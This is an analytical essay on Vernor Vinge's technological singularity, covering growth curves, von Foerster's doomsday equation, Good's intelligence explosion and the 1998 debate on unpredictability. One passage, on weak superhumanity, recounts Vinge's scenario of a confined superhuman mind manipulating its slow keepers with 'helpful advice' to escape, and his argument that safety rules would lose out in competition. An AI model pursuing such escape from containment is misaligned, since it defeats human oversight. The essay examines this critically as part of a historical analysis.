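# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity and whether it breaks the chain of cause and effect

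## Singularities, horizons and three kinds of discontinuity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, the creation of minds more intelligent than any human. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its best-known form in a 1993 essay. He argued that once such minds exist, the models people use to understand human affairs stop working, so nobody living before the event can say much about what follows it.

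Many critics accept that change may accelerate but deny that it would involve a break. They argue that each machine would still come from the workshop that built the one before, every effect would still have causes, and people living through the transition would experience each year as continuous with the last. Some of this is a real disagreement about the future, but much of it comes from the ambiguity of two words. "Singularity" means different things in mathematics and physics, and people on both sides use "discontinuity" in several senses without saying which.

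### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function loses some regular property that it has everywhere nearby. The familiar example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks to zero and has no value at zero. A function can also have a singularity without becoming infinite. The absolute value of x, whose graph is a V, equals zero at the bottom of the V and has no gap, but it has no slope there, because the slope is −1 to the left and +1 to the right.

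A less obvious case comes from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), a study by two physicists of runaway growth in populations and markets. They take a quantity p that obeys p = exp(tp), where t is time. As t rises towards 1/e (about 0.368), p stays finite, rising towards e (about 2.718), but its rate of growth goes to infinity. After t = 1/e, the equation has no real solution.

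Vinge had this wide sense in mind. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained the mathematical half of his analogy as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He explained the physical half as a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before.

Physicists use the word "singularity" for a place where a theory's equations stop giving usable answers. The standard example is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that the curvature of space and time grows without limit. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory is incomplete there, rather than as evidence that something infinite exists.

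Popular accounts often confuse the centre of a black hole with its event horizon, the surface around the centre from within which nothing, including light, can escape. In the simplest black-hole solution, the horizon for a mass M lies at a distance r_s = 2GM/c² from the centre, about three kilometres for the mass of the Sun. The usual way of writing this solution includes a term containing 1/(1 − r_s/r), which becomes infinite at the horizon. This infinity comes from the coordinates, much as lines of longitude meet at the North Pole although the ice there is like the ice anywhere else. A measure of curvature that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, equal to 12r_s²/r⁶, is finite at the horizon and becomes infinite only at the centre, where r = 0.

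A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would cross the horizon without noticing anything, and the known laws would go on working. The only change is that information from inside can no longer reach people outside, although light from outside still reaches the traveller. Vinge's gloss mixes up the horizon and the singularity at the centre, since "the rules change" describes the singularity and "less knowable" fits the horizon better. A future could be impossible for people today to foresee and still follow every law they know.

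### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Forecasts of runaway technology usually rest on one of two curves. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time D:

$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

In exponential growth, the amount that x adds each year is proportional to x. Any given value is a finite number of doublings away, and each doubling takes D years, so the curve never reaches infinity. It also has no special moment. Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, describes this as a symmetry in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), because shifting an exponential in time changes only its scale.

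Hyperbolic growth, in its simplest form, is

$$x(t) = \frac{C}{T - t}$$

where C is a constant and T is a date. Here the yearly addition is proportional to x², so that the percentage rate of growth climbs along with x. The quantity doubles whenever the remaining time T − t halves. If T is a hundred years off, the first doubling takes fifty years, the second twenty-five, the third twelve and a half. After ten doublings about 36 days remain, and infinitely many more doublings still have to fit into them. At T the formula reaches infinity, and after T it gives negative numbers, which for most real quantities is nonsense.

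The curves are hard to tell apart for a long while. If an exponential with a fifty-year doubling time and that hyperbola both start at 1, both reach 2 after fifty years. After seventy-five years the exponential has reached 2.8 and the hyperbola 4, and after ninety-nine years they have reached 3.9 and 100. Plotting 1/x makes the difference easier to see, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line falling to zero. Yakovenko knew of no demographic paper that included this graph for world population.

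Very little feedback is needed to turn exponential growth into a finite-time singularity. Johansen and Sornette point out that it is enough for the percentage growth rate to rise with any positive power of the quantity, however small. Whether a quantity never becomes infinite or does so on a given date can therefore depend on an exponent that is hard to estimate from noisy data.

### The doomsday equation

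The most famous hyperbola in social science appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, called their paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Ecologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors supposed that people, because they communicate and form coalitions, behave more like a single player in a game against nature, and that a larger coalition plays better. So they let the growth rate per head rise with the number of heads. Integrating that assumption gives a hyperbola with an adjustable exponent, which they fitted by least squares to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

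$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent, which is impressive for two thousand years of history. The singular date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. The day, 13 November, was chosen as a joke; Yakovenko notes that it was von Foerster's birthday.

In 2000, there are 26.87 years left. Raising 26.87 to the power 0.99 gives 26.0, and dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives 6.88 billion people. Other years are calculated the same way. FRED's *Table Data*, which reproduces World Bank figures, gives a real population of 3.02 billion in 1960, and FRED's *Population, Total for World* gives 7.92 billion in 2021. Our World in Data's *Population Growth* dates the fourth billion to 1975, the fifth to 1987, the sixth to 1998 and the seventh to 2010. The real populations for 2000 and 2020 in the table are interpolated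 from these figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Formula ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 0.92 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 | 0.93 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 |

For roughly thirty years, the doomsday equation's population predictions were too low. A bibliography maintained by Stuart Umpleby includes a 1987 paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still put the population ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) adds that the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and says the population fell behind the formula in about 1993.

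The growth rate diverged from the formula much earlier than the total did. Under the formula, the rate equals 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which gives 1.7 percent in 1970, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 14 percent in 2020. The real rate was 2.12 percent in 1963 and 2.08 percent in 1970, according to the World Bank series in FRED's *Table Data*, and had fallen to 0.9 percent by 2023, according to Our World in Data. Real growth was therefore faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s and slower from some point in the 1970s, but the total population took most of two decades to fall back to the predicted level. This lag probably explains why published accounts disagree about when the equation failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to within a few years of the 1960 paper, while *Global Population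 and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says it became evident from the late 1970s.

The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, in *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026), reports that many experts now attribute the population boom to medicine, sanitation and food production, which kept more children alive, and not to people having more of them. Once fewer children died, parents had smaller families, and contraception and city life also lowered birth rates. The 1960 paper had called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, and it fell without any such mechanism.

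Von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) told its readers. A formula that reaches infinity at some date must stop describing the world by then, and it usually fails well before. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) shows this algebraically. It derives von Foerster's hyperbola from a more general growth law by assuming that the feedback strength times the population is small. Near the singular date, the population in the formula becomes so large that this assumption fails, and the derivation no longer holds.

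A singularity in a formula can still be useful. Johansen and Sornette treat such singularities as idealisations that never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This seems right for population, since a trend that leads to infinity in 2026 cannot last until 2026, and the acceleration did end. But the singularity is much less help in predicting when the change will come or what will follow it. Using data up to 1998, Johansen and Sornette settled on a critical time of 2052, give or take ten years, though their simpler fit to the same population data gave 2078. Yakovenko, using data up to 2023, gets 2030 and finds that population followed the hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000.

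He then replaces the infinity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. His own data give a population of 8.06 billion in 2023, and at roughly that year's growth rate, it would have passed his peak by 2026. United Nations demographers expect a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084, according to the projection charted by Our World in Data. Replacing a singularity with a smooth peak produces a new formula, which needs as much independent evidence as the old one did.

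### Jumps, breaks in causation and loss of predictability

When people say the singularity would be a discontinuity, they may mean a *jump in a quantity*, in which a measured value goes from one level to another without passing through the values in between. Because data arrive at intervals, people can disagree about how big a step counts as a jump, but the question is about the shape of a curve, which they can inspect.

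They may mean a *break in causation*, an event that does not follow from what came before it. This is a far stronger claim, because even complete knowledge of the world the day before would not account for such an event.

Or they may mean a *loss of predictability*. The event has ordinary causes, and a historian might later trace them all, but a given observer could not have foreseen it.

Any of these can occur without the other two. When a government raises a sales tax from 17.5 to 20 percent at midnight on a date it announced months ahead, the rate jumps but surprises nobody. The decay of a single radioactive atom is about as near as known physics comes to a break in causation, since on the usual reading of quantum mechanics nothing in the atom's past fixes when it will decay. Yet physicists can predict very exactly how much of a large lump will be left in a thousand years. A double pendulum,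 one rod hanging from the end of another, moves smoothly and obeys Newton's laws throughout. But if someone lets it go from high enough, no spectator can predict where it will be a minute later, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

World population after 1960 is like the pendulum case. It grew without a sudden jump, and the slowdown in growth had ordinary causes. Von Foerster's forecast for 2020 was still more than three times the actual population, because a formula and two dozen population counts contained no information about how parents would respond when fewer of their children died.

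The critics reply to Vinge that every effect in the coming decades will have a cause. If this argument works, it rules out a break in causation, but it does not rule out a leap in some measured quantity or a loss of predictability.

### Prediction horizons

Loss of predictability comes in degrees, and it is useful to measure it as a distance in time. An observer with certain knowledge and methods can forecast a quantity one year ahead, two years ahead and so on. The typical error at each distance can then be compared with that of a crude guess, such as "the same as today" or "the long-run average". The observer's *prediction horizon* for that quantity is the distance beyond which the forecasts are no better than the crude guess.

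Under this definition, the horizon depends on the observer and the question, and changing either can move it a long way. The demographer Peter McDonald, cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), considers fertility difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead. The number of seventy-year-olds in 2060 is much easier to predict, because all of them are alive now and death rates at those ages change slowly, so the same demographer's horizon for that question is several times as far away. Changing the observer also matters. An astronomer can give the date of an eclipse centuries in advance, while someone without tables or theory can do little better than guess for next year.

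The claim that the future beyond some event is unpredictable cannot be checked unless we specify who is unable to predict it and in which respects. A horizon may also stay fixed or recede as someone approaches it, depending partly on the growth curve.

Forecasters are poor judges of where their own horizon lies. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have dated doomsday using their equation and the population data of the time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could date it to within about ten years themselves, because they had to extend the data by only 4 percent beyond the last observation. They based these margins on how tightly the data fixed the numbers in the equation, and assumed that the equation itself was right and would hold until doomsday. The world's population growth rate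 peaked three years after the paper went to press.

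## Vinge's argument, 1958 to 1993

In his 1993 essay, Vinge names two people who had come close to his idea. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a "singularity" in human history to a friend, who published the remark in 1958. The statistician I. J. Good explained in 1965 how intelligent machines might design more intelligent ones. According to a later interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge had been using the word "singularity" since a 1982 panel discussion and looked for precursors when he wrote the essay.

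### Von Neumann's remark

Von Neumann, who worked on quantum theory, game theory and the first computers, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) surveyed his life for the American Mathematical Society in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. The next sentence, which Vinge found, describes a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in how people live, which seem to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

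Ulam puts the worry about science in quotation marks, but the sentence about the singularity is his own summary, so it is unclear which of the two men brought up the word. Vinge therefore goes slightly further than the obituary when he writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Ulam (1957) also admitted that the draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that December was "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes.

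Both men knew the technical meaning of "essential singularity", which is the most erratic kind of isolated singularity in a function of a complex number. The function 1/z has a simpler kind at z = 0, because its size grows without limit from whichever direction z approaches. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity there. It goes to infinity as z approaches zero through the positive numbers, and to zero as z approaches through the negative numbers. Along the imaginary axis, its value circles zero forever at a constant distance. On this reading, the remark was about a future whose outcome can't be calculated, and had little to do with infinite growth.

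Ulam may only have meant "fundamental". But on the following page he uses another term from the same branch of mathematics, saying that von Neumann's knowledge of history led him to forecast by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function outward from a region where its values are known, and it cannot pass through a singular point. Ulam thought most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly good, but von Neumann wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

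Ulam's sentence contains nothing about machine intelligence, and Vinge concluded that von Neumann was thinking of "normal progress". For Vinge, superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity. Without them, he thought, the world would only get more technical riches than it could absorb. In the 2001 interview, he accepted that he and von Neumann both expected an unknowable future, but said they had different reasons.

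This difference affects whether anyone could ever recognise the singularity. The creation of a superhuman mind is an event that people could in principle date. If ordinary technological progress is exponential, it has no special moment, so a conversation like von Neumann's could take place in any decade.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might surpass their makers is older than Good's paper. Luke Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of the subject quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the feedback loop. In the lecture *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) proposed that people could have a sufficiently good machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow.

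Three years later, Good (1962) described how it might start. He supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, they could match Newton as a baby. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine and other difficult fields would make great advances every month.

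Vinge quotes the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

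Good's definition guarantees that the machine can out-design its makers, but not that an explosion will follow. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 100 percent better than itself, that machine designs one 50 percent better, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, yet ability levels off at just under five times that of the first machine. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore depends on the assumption that the difficulty of finding improvements does not grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

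He also wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which had 35 years left. No one had built one by the time the century ended.

Vinge thought that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of this kind would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This criticism is a little unfair to Good, who had said in 1959 that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

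Good also anticipated the loss of predictability. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A longer version of his forecast, in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, adds that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way", but Vinge's quotation stops just before those words. Good made these remarks in passing and drew no conclusions from them. Vinge made the limit on human understanding his main subject, and he had come to it through writing fiction.

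### From a rejected story to *Omni*

In 1966, the magazine *Analog* published Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that a computer has made more intelligent. Vinge then tried to sell a story about a human with superhuman intelligence. *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, turned it down with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Campbell's objection concerns the detailed knowledge a novelist needs of a character's plans and conversation. A writer who could work out what a cleverer mind would say would already be that clever. Writers can partly get round this by spending a month on a deduction that the character makes in a second, or by deciding on the answer first and planting the clues afterwards. These methods can portray a character who thinks faster than the author, but they help less with one who has thoughts the author could never have.

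Vinge extended the novelist's difficulty to history in general with a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity". He called this change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and expected people to be quite unable to understand the world after it.

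This is the origin of the black-hole comparison, and Vinge means the centre of the black hole, not its event horizon. A Long Now Foundation essay, which credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would both break down at the centre. The *Omni* passage implies only the failure of prediction, since Vinge describes the transition as impenetrable and beyond understanding, and both descriptions are about the people trying to see into it. A reader who applies the whole comparison to history will also conclude that cause and effect stop working, which the passage does not imply.

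Vinge also thought the singularity already troubled science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between. His claim therefore depends on technology continuing to advance. A war that held technology back would keep superhuman minds from appearing, and people could go on imagining the future in the usual way.

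His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) bases its plot on this difficulty. Its characters travel into the distant future inside spheres in which time stops, and come out to find the Earth empty. Those who left last own the most advanced machines and remember progress speeding up, but even they cannot say whether humanity died out or became something else. Vinge avoids Campbell's objection by describing only what people saw leading up to the event and what is left afterwards, not the event itself.

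### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge presented the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He does not number his steps, and he introduces the wall across the future as something science-fiction writers had already felt. Put in order, his steps are as follows.

1. Technology will soon create minds more intelligent than any human. Computers may "wake up", or large networks may do so together with their users. People may become superhumanly intelligent through close links with computers, or biologists may improve the human brain.
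2. Such minds will make progress much faster, because they will run through possibilities in simulation far more quickly than human thought allows.
3. They will probably create still more intelligent minds, and do so on a shorter time scale.
4. The models with which people understand the world will then stop working, and people will have to discard them.
5. People living before the event therefore face an "opaque wall across the future".

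Vinge treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If each had a 30 percent chance of success and the four routes were independent, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one worked. But he says that the routes through computers, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware. Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, an edition with notes he wrote in 2003, adds that the biological route depends on hardware indirectly. If progress in hardware stalled, all four could fail together.

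Vinge argues for a speed-up by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by producing the animal and letting it live or die, so the world acts as its own simulator. People can ask "what if" in their heads, which Vinge estimates lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would take the world as far from the human past as people are from the lower animals. Developments once expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within the next century, which would require an average speed-up of ten thousand.

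The analogy leaves out how long events in the world take. A faster mind can design a drug trial sooner, but the patients still need months or years to get better or worse. Simulation can replace some of these trials, but only where there is already enough data to trust it. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on how much of progress consists of thinking, which Vinge does not estimate.

Smarter successors on shorter time scales bring back Good's explosion. Vinge says only that there "seems no reason" why it would not happen, which shifts the burden of proof to anyone who doubts it. He calls the result an "exponential runaway", but shrinking time scales can produce hyperbolic growth instead. Suppose that the first machine takes two years to build a successor twice as capable, which takes one year to do the same, and the next six months. After n generations, ability is 2ⁿ times the starting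 level and 4/2ⁿ years remain before a date four years from the start. In terms of the time t in years, this is

$$x(t) = \frac{4}{4 - t}$$

In the formula, ability becomes infinite after four years. Shortening each step does not guarantee this. If the design times were 2 years, 1 year, 2/3 of a year, 1/2 a year and so on, each would be shorter than the last, but their total would grow without limit. Ability would rise very quickly but stay finite at every date. Vinge's argument does not depend on which of these happens, because it requires only that minds soon far exceed our own.

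Vinge's claim that people will have to discard their models is about what people can know. He gives little direct argument for it in the essay, but he explained it more clearly in the 2001 interview, where he said the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. Economists and military planners assume that decision-makers want roughly what humans want and can think of roughly what humans can think of. Neither assumption would be safe if minds of another kind made the important decisions, which is a good reason to distrust the old models. Whether people could build new ones depends largely on what sort of superhuman mind appears.

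### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge calls a mind *weakly superhuman* if it is like a human mind but runs much faster. He uses the idea to answer the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would seem like about half a minute to them. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

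The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the dangerous kind. Both arguments concern Good's condition that the machine be docile. Neither is conclusive, because Vinge assumes in his example that the prisoner wants to escape and does not show that a machine would want to.

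*Strong superhumanity* would involve more than faster thinking. Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what it would be, but he asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever add up to a human insight. If a dog's mind ran at a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the dog would presumably understand algebra no better than before.

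Only the strong kind of superhuman intelligence supports the idea of a wall. A weakly superhuman mind has thoughts that a person could also have, given enough time, so models of human behaviour would still apply to it. But someone who can foresee ten years of human research could see only about five minutes ahead if the researchers were a million times faster. In practice that might feel much like a wall, though a forecaster with equally fast machines could recover much of the lost predictability. Extra time would not help people predict a strongly superhuman mind, because some of its reasons would be beyond human understanding at any speed.

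This leaves a gap in the argument. The comparison with natural selection supports weak superhumanity, a mind that simulates faster, but the wall requires the strong kind. Vinge suggests a way to close the gap in his remark about the dog: if someone cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up, "we might see something different". A weakly superhuman mind could do this kind of rewiring. Vinge guessed that one would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, but at a million times human speed, three weeks amount to more than 57,000 years of thought, which it could spend designing a different sort of mind. This is plausible, but it assumes that minds can be as far above us as we are above dogs, and the example does not show that they can.

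### An event with ordinary causes

Vinge's argument doesn't require a break in causation. He calls the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "the precise cause of this change", and he attributes that creation to improving hardware and to competition between governments, companies and even artists, which he thinks would make any ban ineffective. He suggests the decisive moment might surprise even the researchers, who were "just tweaking some parameters" in models that had until then been "catatonic". If so, a small adjustment would have a very large effect, and some measure of the machines' ability might jump. A historian with access to the laboratory's records could still find out which parameter change caused the jump.

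Vinge also compares the singularity to an avalanche, because small things trigger even the largest one. He says that people have the freedom to "establish initial conditions" and so steer events towards less harmful outcomes. This claim makes sense only if what happens afterwards follows from what people did before. He adds that the right nudge may not be clear, as is usual with avalanches and the double pendulum.

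In the 1993 essay, Vinge replaces the black hole with the shock wave in a compressible flow, such as the one ahead of a blunt object moving faster than sound. This shock moves closer to the object as the object speeds up, and he says the singularity likewise moves closer as change accelerates. The comparison suits a shrinking prediction horizon but fits an opaque wall badly, because engineers routinely calculate the pressure behind a shock from the conditions in front of it. The pressure also rises continuously rather than jumping, within a layer of air that can be less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

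Some passages in the essay describe gradual change. Vinge argues that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, so an immortal mind would have to grow, and would eventually contain everything its original self had been and vastly more. In Wired's *Singular Visionary* (1995), he compared a person to a thimbleful of indigo dye poured into a bathtub and later into larger and larger volumes of water. The dye is never replaced, but after enough pourings nobody would recognise the colour. If people became their own successors in this way, which Vinge regarded as the best outcome, they would pass through the singularity step by step. The wall would exist only for people who looked at it from before the change or who stayed as they were.

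### Where the rhetoric outruns the argument

Vinge mixes claims about how fast things will happen with claims about what people can know, and he supports some much better than others.

| Claim in the 1993 essay | Concerns | Support Vinge gives |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman minds will speed up progress | Speed | Human thought compared with natural selection |
| They will create smarter successors sooner | Speed | He sees no reason why not |
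| The change may come "in the blink of an eye" | Speed | A story in which it takes hours |
| The trigger may surprise even the researchers | Knowledge | An imagined remark by one of them |
| People must discard their models | Knowledge | The rise of humankind among the animals |
| An opaque wall lies across the future | Knowledge | The experience of science-fiction writers |

Evidence that change is speeding up does not by itself show that people will be unable to predict the results. A nuclear bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, yet physicists can estimate the yield beforehand. Slow change can also be impossible to foresee, and in his 2003 notes Vinge allowed for a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or even more than a century.

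The evidence for the wall comes mainly from novelists, who need to imagine the future in more detail than most forecasters do. Vinge says that writers could once place unknowable futures millions of years away, but now found that even an interplanetary civilisation lay beyond the wall. An author who cannot write convincing dialogue for the inhabitants of 2100 might still be able to say something useful about how much energy they will use. But Vinge goes from the failure of detailed stories to "the unknowable", a term that covers every question about the future. Two years later, according to Elon University's record of the *Wired* interview, he explained the name "singularity" by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

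Vinge did not write as if this were true, and his essay contains a fair number of guesses about the world after the singularity. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech, and could copy and merge parts of themselves. Machines of roughly human ability would still have jobs inside larger systems, and physical extinction was one possibility for people. He recommended considering what strong superhumanity is like, which he thought would produce the best guesses. Some of these guesses may be wrong, but anyone who makes them assumes that people can know something about what lies beyond the wall. The debates of the following years began from this difficulty, and in them Vinge explained how much he thought people could still know.

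Editing made the language stronger. At the NASA symposium, Vinge wrote that "from the human point of view" the change would be a throwing away of all the previous rules. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, omits that qualification and calls the change "a throwing-away of all the human rules". The qualification had limited the sentence to how the event would look to people. A reader of the magazine version could easily think that the rules of cause and effect were among those to go, although "human rules" more naturally means the regularities of human affairs. The magazine version does soften the claim about models slightly, by saying that people must discard "our old models", which leaves room for new ones.

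### Vinge's dates

In 1993, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, so Vinge added dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The two statements do not quite match, since the thirty years would end in 2023.

He based the range largely on the steady improvement of hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the power of the human brain, which meant between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, that gap would close in about fifteen years. Another minority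 suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. At the same rate of doubling, that gap would take about fifty years to close, delaying the event until well past 2030.

Vinge also thought that software would be difficult to develop, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. His latest date therefore assumes that the brain's computing power is not near the top of Moravec's range, and it leaves few years for programming. He wrote that a levelling off of performance curves, beginning in the early 2000s, would count against him. He expected this if the high estimates of neurons' computing power were right, or if machines could not think at all, because people would then be unable to automate the design of better chips. He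 thought this period would look like a golden age but would also be an end of progress. In 2003, two years before his earliest date, he still considered the range reasonable. By then he thought the strongest argument against the singularity was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn how to organise it into a superhuman mind.

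## The 1998 debate on whether the future beyond is unknowable

In 1998, a group of writers and researchers asked Vinge how he could make guesses about a world he called unknowable. Robin Hanson, who later became an economist at George Mason University, organised the exchange because he thought conversations about the singularity covered too many topics to examine any one properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists the 34 people he invited to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Good, Drexler, Moravec and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky were invited but did not take part. Thirteen people sent comments, and Vinge answered each of them.

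Two weeks of open discussion followed in September on the Extropians list, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits such as ageing. Hanson later published fifteen of the messages, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

People who heard Vinge's argument usually doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. In his replies, Vinge noted that the participants in the 1998 debate were different. They most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

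### Three ideas under one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that different authors used "the singularity" for different things, and that the same author sometimes did so on different occasions. He separated three meanings, which Tim Tyler quotes in full in *The Singularity is Nonsense*:

- **Verticality:** a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
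- **Unpredictability:** a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

None of these breaks causation. Verticality need not involve a jump, since a very steep curve can still pass through every value. Unpredictability means that almost no question can be answered in advance, which is the most extreme loss of predictability.

Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three but had not said which belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people could still predict a good deal, would that be a singularity? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question. But the answer determines what would count as evidence against Vinge.

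Vinge answered by reducing his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called verticality a plausible side effect. His definition therefore combined Bostrom's superintelligence with a much milder version of unpredictability.

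Vinge also explained that he had liked the word "singularity" because it suggested a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". This is a weaker claim than the opaque wall of 1993, because people may still be able to find that description.

### Bostrom's case for steering and predicting

Bostrom doubted that the future would be unpredictable even if the other two claims were true. He pointed out that the unpredictability claim means people cannot know about the world after the singularity, not just that they know little about it. If so, nobody could foresee how their actions now would affect that world, and nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity turn out well.

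This objection shows that almost no one who worries about the outcome can believe the future is unpredictable. That includes Vinge, who urged people in 1993 to set the initial conditions with care and wrote in 1998 that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". The objection does not prove that the future is predictable, since the future could be unknowable even if that were inconvenient.

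People need very little knowledge to have a reason to steer the future. Suppose engineers can choose between two designs, one with a 50 percent chance of a good outcome and the other with a 51 percent chance. They should choose the second, even though they know almost nothing about what will happen. Unpredictability would remove every reason to steer only if it prevented people from knowing about even a one-point difference.

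Bostrom also listed some things he thought people could predict. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He did not explain why, but presumably he thought that more matter and energy would help with almost any goal.

This prediction conflicts with Vinge's explanation of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations. Vinge had suggested that advanced civilisations are so strange that there is no way to interact with them. If Bostrom was right, they would be hard to miss, so the lack of any sign of them would suggest that nobody within view has built a superintelligence. It could also mean that Bostrom's prediction was wrong. In a reply to the novelist David Brin, Vinge conceded that intelligent species destroying themselves would explain the paradox better than the singularity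 does.

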